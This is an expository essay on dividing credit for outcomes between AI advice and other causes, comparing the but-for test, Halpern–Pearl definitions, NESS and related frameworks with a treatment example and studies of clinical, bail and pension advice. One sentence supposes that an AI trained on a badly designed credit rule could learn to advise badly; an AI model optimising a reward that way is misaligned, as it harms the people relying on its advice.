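# Dividing credit for an outcome between AI advice and its other causes

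## What it means to credit advice with a later result

Credit attribution is the problem of working out how much each cause contributed to an outcome. Philosophers, lawyers, statisticians and computer scientists have studied it, mostly for harms such as injuries and crashes. Advice from AI systems raises the same problem, and the delay between advice and result makes it awkward to solve. People ask chatbots and specialised tools about medicines, pensions and court cases, and the result may take months or years to arrive. By then, the person's own choices, other people and chance have also affected it.

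Rules for dividing the credit exist, but they often divide it differently when applied to the same facts. A small medical example shows these differences.

### The treatment example

A patient has an illness that will not clear up by itself, and one drug cures it. Four things happen. Each has a letter, which equals 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

- A: an AI system recommends the right drug to the doctor.
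- G: the doctor favours the same drug unprompted.
- H: the patient takes the drug for a year.
- R: the patient recovers.

All four variables equal 1. If A were 0, the AI would have stayed silent. H equals 1 if the patient keeps to whatever treatment the doctor prescribes, so it can equal 1 even in an imagined case where the doctor prescribes nothing. Recovery requires both the prescription and the year of pills.

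The example has two versions, which differ in how the doctor comes to prescribe the drug. In version 1, the doctor prescribes it if the AI recommends it or if the doctor already favours it. Both conditions hold, and either would have been enough, which philosophers call overdetermination. In version 2, the doctor waits for the AI, acts on its recommendation if one arrives, and prescribes unprompted only if none does. This is a case of preemption, because the recommendation leads to the prescription while the doctor's own judgement remains an unused backup.

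A structural causal model makes such stories exact. It consists of a set of variables and, for each one, an equation stating how other variables and background conditions fix its value. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gives a plain introduction to these models in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014). Let D stand for the prescription, and let B stand for the doctor prescribing on personal initiative. Version 1 then has two equations:

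D = max(A, G)
R = min(D, H)

Version 2 has three:

B = min(G, 1 − A)
D = max(A, B)
R = min(D, H)

With values of 0 and 1, "max" equals 1 when at least one of its inputs is 1, and "min" equals 1 only when all of them are. Each equation works like an assignment in a computer program, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and never the reverse. If the patient had recovered by a miracle, that would not mean anyone had prescribed anything. The values of A, G and H come from background conditions outside the model, such as the doctor's schooling and the patient's habits, and these conditions can include chance. Halpern keeps the equations deterministic and puts whatever varies from case to case in the background conditions.

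An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. A counterfactual is what the equations then yield for the same case and background. To find what would have happened in version 2 had the AI been silent, we replace the equation for A with A = 0. The doctor's opinion stays as it was, so G = 1. Then B = min(1, 1) = 1, so D = 1 and R = 1. The doctor prescribes the drug anyway, and the patient recovers.

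Setting A to 0 differs from learning that the AI was silent. Learning of its silence might lead someone to suspect an obscure illness, and so to doubt that the doctor recognised it either. Setting A to 0 gives no such evidence about the illness. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) recounts that the philosopher David Lewis made the same distinction in the 1970s by holding the past fixed up to the moment of the imagined change.

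| Intervention | Version 1: D | Version 1: R | Version 2: B | Version 2: D | Version 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual case) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A = 0 and G = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The but-for test

The most familiar test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened anyway. Lawyers call it the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of an injury if and only if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. Halpern thinks it is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases, where courts decide who must pay for a harm.

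As the table shows, H, the patient's persistence, is the only one of the three contributors that passes the test in either version. It therefore counts as a cause of the recovery, while the AI's correct recommendation and the doctor's correct judgement do not. The prescription also passes, but the AI and the doctor were each in a position to bring it about, so its passing doesn't show which of them was responsible for it. The advice therefore gets no credit under this test.

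This is hard to accept, because the last row of the table shows that A and G were necessary as a pair. The patient still recovers if one of them is removed, but stays ill if both are. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that the test fails in cases of both overdetermination and preemption because changing any single candidate cause doesn't change the outcome.

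Intuitions about the two versions nevertheless differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates preemption with two assassins who agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. One fires, and the other sees this and holds fire. On Lewis's theory, the first assassin's act caused the death and preempted the second's, which was only a potential cause. Version 2 has the same structure, with the AI as the assassin who fires and the doctor's own judgement as the one who holds back. Version 1 is a case of symmetrical overdetermination. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases, so he declined to test theories on them. Halpern and Judea Pearl later devised a definition of actual cause that extends the but-for test to both patterns.

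The two versions also have identical columns for R, and would for every combination of A, G and H, since in both the patient recovers exactly when H holds and at least one of A and G does. They differ only in how the patient recovers, which only the variable B records, so a modeller who leaves B out has one model for two different stories. Halpern notes, for example, that if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can conclude from it that smoking caused a cancer. Some disputes about what caused a result are therefore about which variables belong in the model.

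### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether AI advice "worked" may have any of these in mind:

- Does advice of this kind help on average?
- Did this piece of advice cause this result?
- What share of the result belongs to the advice?
- Who deserves praise or blame for the result?

Statisticians have long studied the gap between the average and the single case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates it with a lawsuit. In 2014 more than three thousand women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had done so in the individual women. The court held that they had not established the general claim for the lower doses. It was willing to consider that claim for the highest dose, but the plaintiffs in the two cases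 chosen for close attention failed to show that Lipitor had caused their own diabetes.

More data of the ordinary kind may not settle a claim about an individual case. Before a woman takes the drug, we don't know whether she will develop diabetes. Afterwards, as Dawid and Musio observe, everyone knows that she took the drug and that she fell ill. It is still uncertain whether the drug caused her illness.

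AI Consult, a tool used in Kenyan clinics, uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and raises an alert if something looks wrong. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect.

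NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a different kind of evidence from Vyonne Njeri, a clinician who uses the tool. She thought a feverish four-month-old boy had a cold. The tool prompted her to check his heart, she heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. This is a but-for claim about one child, and it is believable because we can trace each step from the alert to the diagnosis. The trial neither supports nor undermines it. A co-author of the trial told NPR that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful average difference. A 14-day measure would also miss much of the benefit of finding a heart defect early.

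Even when we know an average effect precisely, we may not know the effect in individual cases. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, so the two are equally good on average. But the first kills no one, while one in ten patients given the second die from it when they would have survived untreated. Survival rates alone would not show this difference or the difference in credit. If the two treatments work independently of who would have survived untreated, the first saved three in eight of its survivors and the second saved four in eight.

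Showing that advice was a cause of a result does not determine how much of the credit the advice deserves. In a version of the treatment example where the doctor does not favour the drug (G = 0), the recovery depends as much on the patient's year of pills as on the AI's recommendation. Both pass the but-for test, because the patient would not have recovered if either had been missing. Giving each full credit would therefore count one recovery twice. Dividing the credit requires a further rule, and the best known is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory.

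Praise and blame also depend on what people knew and what they ought to have done. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, but the doctor may not be to blame if they had no idea that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame takes knowledge into account but leaves out intentions and available alternatives, both of which they say moral judgement needs.

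Responsibility can also exist without causation. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) considers systems in which an AI decides the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a human. Suppose the AI makes a mistake without asking for help, and the human would have made the same mistake, so asking would have changed nothing. The paper still assigns responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for asking, because it holds that a trustworthy system should always consider the possible benefit of a human check. This judgment rests on standards of conduct and could not be reached by counting causes.

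### Why advice is hard to credit

Unlike a drug, which acts directly on the body, advice has an effect only when somebody takes it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) build this into the formal set-up of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Let Z record whether a decision maker sees an AI recommendation, D the decision and Y the outcome. They assume that Y(1, d) = Y(0, d) for every decision d, which means that a given decision leads to the same outcome whether or not the decision maker saw a recommendation. The advice can therefore affect Y only through D.

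In a study of bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, a simple risk-scoring formula recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and a random draw decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it and about 70% when the judge did not. Most of the agreement therefore came from judges already leaning the same way, as in version 1 of the treatment example. Showing judges the recommendation did not change the rate of mistaken decisions. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the wider research on courts and concluded that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

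AI advice had more influence in a pension experiment. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, then showed each of them either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and let them revise. The difference between the two groups' final choices was about 37% of the difference between the recommendations. Four in five people revised, and those who did moved about halfway to the recommendation on average. The final portfolio was a blend of the person's first choice and the AI's recommendation, which is more realistic than the treatment example, where the doctor follows the advice either entirely or not at all.

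People's impressions of advice are a poor guide to how much it affected the result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, after talking to another person, or with no advice. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ across the three groups. Assigning credit based on those judgments would have credited the AI for decisions it did not change.

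People also don't reliably filter advice for quality. In an earlier review of 1,469 patient records from the Kenyan clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians left their notes unchanged after the AI's feedback in 62% of cases, yet 67 of 115 actively harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. So even a good estimate of how often people follow an AI is a weak basis for guessing whether someone followed it in a particular case.

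Other causes can also affect the outcome in the time between the decision and the result. In the treatment example, a year passes between the prescription and the recovery, during which the patient might not persist with the treatment or something else could go wrong. In the Kenyan trial the delay was only two weeks, but the effect of the advice was still hard to trace. Expert reviewers found that clinicians with the AI wrote appropriate treatment plans more often, but there was no clear difference in treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues attributed this partly to the small number of failures and partly to the many influences on a patient's health besides care in the clinic.

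Confounding is also a problem when advice isn't assigned at random, because whatever leads people to seek advice may itself affect the result. For example, doctors might consult an AI mainly about their most puzzling patients, who would do worse than other patients even if the advice helped all of them.

Crediting advice with a result also requires specifying a baseline, because "without the advice" could refer to several alternatives. Richens and colleagues make the alternative an explicit part of their definition of harm. For a medicine, the natural comparison may be a placebo, while for a negligent decision it is standard clinical practice. The pension experiment compared one recommendation with another and had no group without advice, so its 37% does not measure what the advice added to people's own thinking. Qi and colleagues compare a human and AI working together with a human working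 alone.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result of the but-for test. Suppose the AI in the treatment example could also recommend a wrong drug. In version 2, the doctor relies on personal judgement only if the AI is silent, so a wrong recommendation would have led the doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, and the patient would have stayed ill. The right advice therefore passes the test when compared with wrong advice but fails when compared with silence. In version 1, it fails in both comparisons because the doctor's own opinion is enough for the prescription. Neither baseline is correct in general. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to know what doctors would do without it, while a hospital choosing between two systems needs to know what the other one would have recommended. The treatment example uses silence as the baseline.

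### What a rule might have to do

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) list properties that a rule for dividing blame among agents who act together over time should have. The total blame is the difference between the best expected performance the group could achieve and the expected performance of its actual behaviour. Most of these properties also apply to rules for dividing credit.

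A rule should give no credit to a non-contributor. In the strict sense used here, a factor is a non-contributor only if adding it to any group of the other factors never changes what that group can achieve. The colour of the doctor's tie fits this definition, but the AI's recommendation doesn't in either version, because it would have secured the prescription if the doctor had not favoured the drug. The recommendation still fails the but-for test, so a rule can meet this requirement and give advice more credit than that test does.

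The shares should add up to the total, a requirement known as efficiency. A weaker requirement is that they never exceed the total. Used as a rule for shares, the but-for test breaks even the weaker requirement, as in the case of the two recoveries.

Equal contributors should get equal shares of credit. Triantafyllou and colleagues treat two contributors as equal if adding either one to any group of the others would make the same difference to the result. By that standard, the AI's recommendation and the doctor's judgement are equal in both versions of the treatment example, because the results match in every case. In version 2, the doctor acted on the recommendation and did not use their own judgement. Giving the recommendation more credit for that reason requires a different definition of equality, one that also considers how the result came about.

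Better advice should earn at least as much credit as worse advice. The original version of this requirement concerns blame. If everyone else's behaviour is fixed, an agent's blame must not rise when it switches to behaviour with an equal or better expected result. The requirement matters most if the shares have consequences. For example, a developer who trained an AI on its share of the credit could teach it to advise badly if the rule for dividing credit lacked this property. Because the requirement concerns expected results, it does not penalise sound advice that turns out badly through bad luck.

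To divide credit in practice, someone must be able to compute the shares from obtainable evidence. This is hard for every rule that relies on counterfactuals, because nobody ever observes the same patient both with and without a treatment, as Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026) stress in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) also point out in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that models that fit the same data equally well can imply different counterfactuals. Their earlier paper adds the safeguard that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the evidence about how the agents behave is incomplete. They name it after the jurist William Blackstone, for his maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to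 suffer. The matching safeguard for credit would be that an AI's share must not grow just because nobody wrote down what the doctor already thought.

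## Thrown rocks and the Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause

The but-for test gives the AI's recommendation no credit even in version 2 of the treatment example, where the doctor prescribed the drug because the AI recommended it. In 2001, Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause meant for such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which compares the versions. All three versions apply the but-for test in an imagined situation where some variables are held at fixed values, but they differ in which values they allow.

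### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. We want to say that Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not, but neither throw passes the but-for test.

The simplest model has three variables. ST equals 1 if Suzy throws, BT equals 1 if Billy throws, and BS equals 1 if the bottle shatters:

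BS = max(ST, BT)

Suzy's throw does pass the test if we suppose that Billy didn't throw. With BT set to 0, the bottle shatters if she throws and survives if she doesn't. But Billy's throw also passes if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw, because the equation treats the two of them alike. It leaves out the fact that Suzy's rock hit the bottle, which is why we blame her.

Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, SH for Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and BH for Billy's rock hitting it:

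SH = ST
BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
BS = max(SH, BH)

Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's has not. In the actual case, Suzy's rock hits (SH = 1) and Billy's doesn't (BH = 0). If we hold BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0, so that Suzy doesn't throw, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw passes the test. Billy's throw fails because setting BT to 0 leaves SH at 1, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

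In the imagined situation, Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and somehow misses. This is strange, but it removes the backup so that we can see whether the process that actually broke the bottle depended on Suzy's throw.

Engineers face the same choice of variables when they draw fault trees, which are diagrams tracing a system's failure back to failures of its parts. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use the example of the "fish doorbell" in the Dutch city of Utrecht. Members of the public watch an underwater camera and ring when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to act. Caltais and colleagues show that two trees can fail under the same combinations of faults and still have different actual causes. They think this is right, because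 the intermediate events in a tree are real events that people could intervene on.

### The three conditions

Write M for the model, u for the background conditions and φ for the outcome. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model with that background. Square brackets mark an intervention, so (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] φ means that φ would be true if we set X to x′. The symbol ¬ means "not". In the 2015 version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

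- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With W frozen at its actual values, changing X prevents the outcome.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

For Suzy's throw, X is ST, x′ is 0, and W contains only BH, frozen at 0. Halpern calls this choice of W, w and x′ a witness. If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

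X can also be a group of variables that are jointly a cause, with each variable only part of that cause. AC3 keeps irrelevant variables out of the group. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause of the fire.

### What each version allows us to hold fixed

The original definition of 2001 lets us set W to any values at all, including ones that never occurred. We can simply imagine that Billy didn't throw. To stop Billy's throw from passing in the same way, the definition needs a further condition: with the cause in place and W at its imagined values, the outcome must still occur even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. In symbols, with Z′ for any group of the remaining variables and z for their actual values:

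(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ

To test whether Billy's throw is a cause, we can imagine that Suzy didn't throw. If we then return BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle doesn't break even though Billy throws. His throw is therefore not a cause, because the further condition fails.

Pearl and Mark Hopkins then found a counterexample. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because we may imagine that B shot and C didn't, in which case the death would depend on A. The 2005 update rules this out by requiring that, with the gun loaded, the prisoner still die when we impose only some of the imagined values. If we remove C's shot but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading of the gun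 is no longer a cause.

The 2015 version drops the further condition and restricts W to actual values. This gives the right answer about the prisoner directly, since no set of actual facts makes his death depend on A. It also avoids some odd results about elections. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, nobody thinks B's two supporters caused A's victory, and none of the three versions implies it. But if a third candidate, C, also runs and gets no votes, B's supporters become causes of A's victory under the original and updated versions. This is because those versions allow a scenario in which eight of A's voters switch to C, leaving A one vote ahead of C. If one of B's supporters then also voted for C, A would only tie. The 2015 version does not allow this scenario, because those eight people did not vote for C.

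Halpern proves that anything that is a cause, or part of a cause, in the 2015 version is also a cause in the other two. The converse is false, as the election shows. The 2015 version, called the modified version below, is therefore the strictest of the three.

### The advice in the two versions of the treatment example

In version 1, if we set A to 0, the patient still recovers, whether or not we hold G, D or H at its actual value of 1. The advice is therefore not a cause by itself under the modified definition, and neither is the doctor's judgement. Only setting both A and G to 0 prevents the recovery, so the pair is a joint cause, and the advice is part of it.

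Under the original and updated versions of the definition, the advice is a cause in its own right, because we may suppose that the doctor has no opinion (G = 0), and the recovery then depends on the AI.

Halpern sees merit in both answers. It is natural to call each of two sufficient factors a cause, but the modified version usefully distinguishes cases in which either factor was enough from cases in which both were necessary. If the doctor had needed both the recommendation and a favourable opinion, each would have been a cause by itself. Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as a synonym for "cause", which removes much of the disagreement about version 1 but loses the distinction.

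In version 2, the actual value of B (the doctor prescribing on personal initiative) is 0. Holding B at 0 and setting A to 0 gives D = max(0, 0) = 0 and R = 0, so the advice is an actual cause of the recovery. The doctor's judgement is not an actual cause, because the AI's recommendation still produces the prescription when G is set to 0. It is also not part of a joint cause with the advice, because the advice satisfies AC2 on its own and AC3 excludes anything superfluous.

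*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* applies the same reasoning to a fictional bank that rejects every loan applicant who is not a man and checks the credit scores of men only. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because the bank would then check her score and reject her for bad credit. Changing only her score wouldn't help either, because the bank would never look at it. But she did not actually fail a credit check, and if we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan. Her gender was therefore a cause of the rejection. The paper contrasts this verdict with common machine-learning tools that split the responsibility about evenly between gender and credit.

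These verdicts depend on which variables the modeler includes, and that choice can be contentious. Halpern describes a forest fire in which lightning struck and someone dropped a match, either of which would have been enough to start the fire. In the simple model, the lightning and the match are a joint cause. If we add a variable for "a match without lightning", the lightning becomes a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause.

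The same manoeuvre works on version 1 of the treatment example. Adding B turns it into version 2, where the advice is a cause and the doctor's judgement is not. But we could equally well reverse the roles, with a variable for "the AI recommends the drug and the doctor has no opinion":

B′ = min(A, 1 − G)
D = max(G, B′)

Now the doctor's judgement is a cause and the advice is an unused backup. Halpern defends this sensitivity by arguing that adding the variable shows what the modeller cares about. That is reasonable when the modeller has no stake in the answer. But a company selling the AI would prefer the equations of version 2, a doctor with a reputation to protect would prefer the reversed ones, and they could not determine who was right from any amount of data on A, G, H and R. They would need evidence about the process, such as a note showing whether the doctor had chosen the drug before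 reading the recommendation.

### The bodyguard and the assassin

Holding facts fixed can also make something a cause under the definition when nobody would call it one. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin sees this and adds poison, but only to make the bodyguard look good, and would have added none without the antidote. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so under all three versions of the definition the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern agrees that this seems unreasonable, since the antidote only neutralised poison that was added because of it.

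To deal with such cases, Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. A witness then counts only if the situation it involves is at least as normal as what actually happened. In this story the assassin never poisons coffee that has no antidote in it, so the witness involves an abnormal situation and no longer counts, which means the antidote is no longer a cause.

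This repair has a consequence for version 2 of the treatment example. Move the doctor's opinion and the patient's persistence into the background, where both equal 1. For the coffee, let K equal 1 if it contains the antidote, N equal 1 if it stays free of poison, and S equal 1 if the victim survives. The two stories then have these equations:

Treatment: B = 1 − A, R = max(A, B)
Coffee: N = 1 − K, S = max(K, N)

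The two sets of equations differ only in their letters, and the actual values are the same. Any definition that considers only equations and values must therefore count both the advice and the antidote as causes, or neither. To credit only the advice, we need some other difference between the cases, and normality is one candidate. A busy doctor who favours a drug might well forget to prescribe it without a prompt, so the witness for the advice describes a fairly ordinary situation. But if this doctor never forgets, that witness looks as abnormal as the one for the antidote, and the advice loses its credit under the modified version. If G is in the model, the original and updated versions also allow a witness in which the doctor has no opinion about the drug, and nothing about that situation is abnormal.

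So whether the advice counts as a cause can depend on the normality ranking, which the modeller has to supply. Two people who agree about every event and equation could still disagree about whether the advice was a cause.

### Agents who respond to one another

Triantafyllou and colleagues found a bodyguard case that normality does not fix. The bodyguard can put the antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the assassin's choice fixed and move the antidote to the wine, the victim survives. The bodyguard's choice is therefore a cause of death under the modified version, although the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Adding normality makes the result worse. It excludes every witness, because any situation in which the antidote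 and the poison end up in the same drink is abnormal, given what the assassin intends. The death then has no cause, even though the assassin poisoned the wine.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties that a definition should have when agents respond to each other's actions. Under the first, Counterfactual Eligibility, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined situation as in the actual one. Otherwise we may still hold the action fixed, but it isn't a cause. The second, Actual Cause-Witness Minimality, extends AC3 to the facts that we hold fixed. The cause and those facts, taken together, must not contain a smaller set that would also suffice. This rules out the bodyguard's choice of drink, since the assassin's choice is enough by itself.

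Their own definition has both properties. If we apply it to version 2 of the treatment example, with A as the AI's action and B as the doctor's, the advice is still a cause. We hold fixed the doctor's failure to prescribe unprompted, because the doctor was responding to the recommendation. But since the equations match, the antidote in the coffee is also still a cause, and the definition still needs normality to exclude it.

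Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to find out how often the properties matter. Two agents following fixed rules played against two partly random opponents. Each player starts with cards numbered from 1 to N. In each round the game reveals a prize card, all four players choose a card to play, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers took 50 games that the agents had failed to win and searched for the sets of plays that had caused the failure.

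The lists of causes were long even for simple games. In one game, each player had five cards and matched the prize in every round, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. By the researchers' own definition, that draw had 19 combinations of a cause and a witness.

The two agents had six cards each, so they made 12 plays per game. In at least half of these games, the modified version included two or more plays that Counterfactual Eligibility excludes, and the but-for test included three or more. Most games had at least 13 actual causes under the modified version, and in most of them at least four causes violated the minimality property.

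The researchers then corrected the violations and recalculated each agent's responsibility using several formulas. Added up across the two agents, responsibility changed by at most 50% to 112% in any one game, depending on the formula, and a typical change could be much smaller. Correcting the minimality violations changed Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility in only one of the 250 games, but this measure was the most sensitive to violations of Counterfactual Eligibility.

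The violations are errors only if one accepts the two properties, which rest on intuitions about examples involving assassins. But the experiment shows that a dispute over such odd examples can greatly change who gets blamed in an ordinary game. The conditions were also unusually good, because the researchers knew every player's strategy and every random draw, and nobody has comparable information about a doctor.

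### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers developed a different approach, which starts from what was enough to produce the outcome. The legal scholar Richard Wright introduced the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s, building on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work of 1959. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a similar idea in 1965.

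The test is easy to apply to version 1 of the treatment example. The AI's recommendation and the patient's year of pills were together sufficient for recovery, but the pills alone were not, so the recommendation is a cause. By the same reasoning, the doctor's judgement is also a cause, and each counts as a full cause.

Halpern complained in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) that the test looks precise but never defines "sufficient". Version 2 shows why the term needs a definition. If the doctor favours the drug and the patient persists, recovery follows whether or not the AI gives advice. In a purely logical sense, those two facts are sufficient. The doctor's judgement is a necessary member of that set, so it would count as a cause even though it was only an idle backup.

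Wright answers by distinguishing logical from causal sufficiency, as Beckers explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020). Causal sufficiency requires a chain of causal laws whose conditions all actually held. The doctor's judgement leads to a prescription only through the doctor's own initiative, which requires the AI to be silent. The AI was not silent, so one of the chain's conditions did not hold, and the doctor's judgement is not a cause.

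Wright opposes counterfactual accounts of causation and doubts that structural equations can capture it. Beckers thinks Wright is rejecting a useful tool along with some bad definitions. Structural equations and Wright's causal laws both run in one direction, from causes to effects, so the equations can express the laws. Beckers formally defines a set of facts as sufficient for a variable's value if that variable's equation yields the value whatever values the other variables take. Beckers then adds a weak requirement that the cause made some difference, and calls the result the Counterfactual NESS definition.

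Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, combined six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions of cause. Several were equivalent and one was impossible to satisfy, which left six. One of these is the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The original and updated versions match none of them, although Pearl had first presented his approach as a way to make the NESS idea precise. This gives a reason, independent of intuitions about rocks and bottles, to prefer the modified version.

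Beckers recommends a different one of the six definitions. Roughly, a fact is a cause if it and some other actual facts together guarantee the outcome through a network of intermediate steps, and if, when we change it, those other facts no longer guarantee the outcome through any part of that network. In version 1, the recommendation and the patient's persistence guarantee recovery through the prescription, whatever the doctor thinks. If silence replaced the recommendation, the guarantee would disappear, so the advice is a cause by itself.

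### Starting from what causal claims are for

All the definitions so far draw partly on intuitions about examples. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, asks instead why anyone would want to know about actual causes, given that a full causal model already specifies what would happen under every intervention. Beckers answers that we are seldom sure of the model, and that claims about actual causes help us communicate it and test whether it is right.

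If our model is just the simplest one that fits the evidence, we should also take seriously some models with fewer causal links, in which more things are possible. Beckers builds these "structural simplifications" by deleting a link and leaving open whatever that link determined. One event is an actual cause of another if the second depends on the first in at least one permissible simplification.

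In Suzy's case, we can delete the link from Billy's rock hitting to the bottle shattering. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but it may or may not shatter if her rock doesn't hit. It might have survived if she had not thrown, so her throw is a cause. The other permissible simplifications all disconnect Billy's throw from the bottle, so his throw is not a cause. In version 2 of the treatment example, we can likewise delete the link from the doctor's initiative to the prescription. There might then have been no prescription without the recommendation, so the recommendation is a cause.

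This gives a reason for the step in the Halpern–Pearl definition that looked arbitrary. We ignore the backup because we might be wrong about it. That worry is sensible in the treatment example, where the least certain claim is usually that the doctor would have prescribed the drug anyway. Beckers reports that the verdicts are almost identical to those of the 2021 definition.

| Definition | Advice, version 1 | Doctor's judgement, version 1 | Advice, version 2 | Doctor's judgement, version 2 |
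|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Original and updated Halpern–Pearl | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl | Part of a joint cause | Part of a joint cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| NESS test with causal sufficiency | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |
| Beckers's 2021 and 2025 definitions | Cause | Cause | Cause | Not a cause |

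### Is there one right definition?

Pluralists about actual causation think that no single definition is correct and that different purposes call for different ones. The history of the subject gives them some support, since for two decades researchers have proposed definitions, found counterexamples and replaced them. Beckers thinks it is unrealistic to expect this method to produce agreement, because there are too many examples and even more intuitions about them. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

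Beckers still argues that one definition is better than its rivals, and Halpern recommends the modified version, so neither draws the pluralist conclusion outright. But if usefulness is the standard, pluralism is hard to avoid, because people use causal claims for different purposes. An engineer investigating a fault may want every factor that contributed to it, and the original version is a reasonable choice for that. Someone working out which single change would have prevented the fault needs the but-for test.

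The table is a reason not to overstate the differences between the definitions. Apart from the but-for test, they agree completely about version 2, and in version 1 they disagree only about whether the advice is a cause or part of one. The larger disagreements in this section came from the choice of variables and the normality ranking, and choosing a definition settles neither. Pluralism also creates a practical problem where money or blame is at stake, since each party can pick the definition that suits it. To prevent this, the parties would have to agree on a definition before they knew the outcome.

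### How hard the causes are to compute

Even with a complete model, finding the causes can take a lot of computation. Halpern shows that checking a single-variable cause under the modified version is NP-complete, so a proposed witness is easy to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking a joint cause is somewhat harder, because one must also show that no smaller group of variables would suffice. Checking causes under the original and updated versions falls into higher complexity classes, which is another argument for the modified one.

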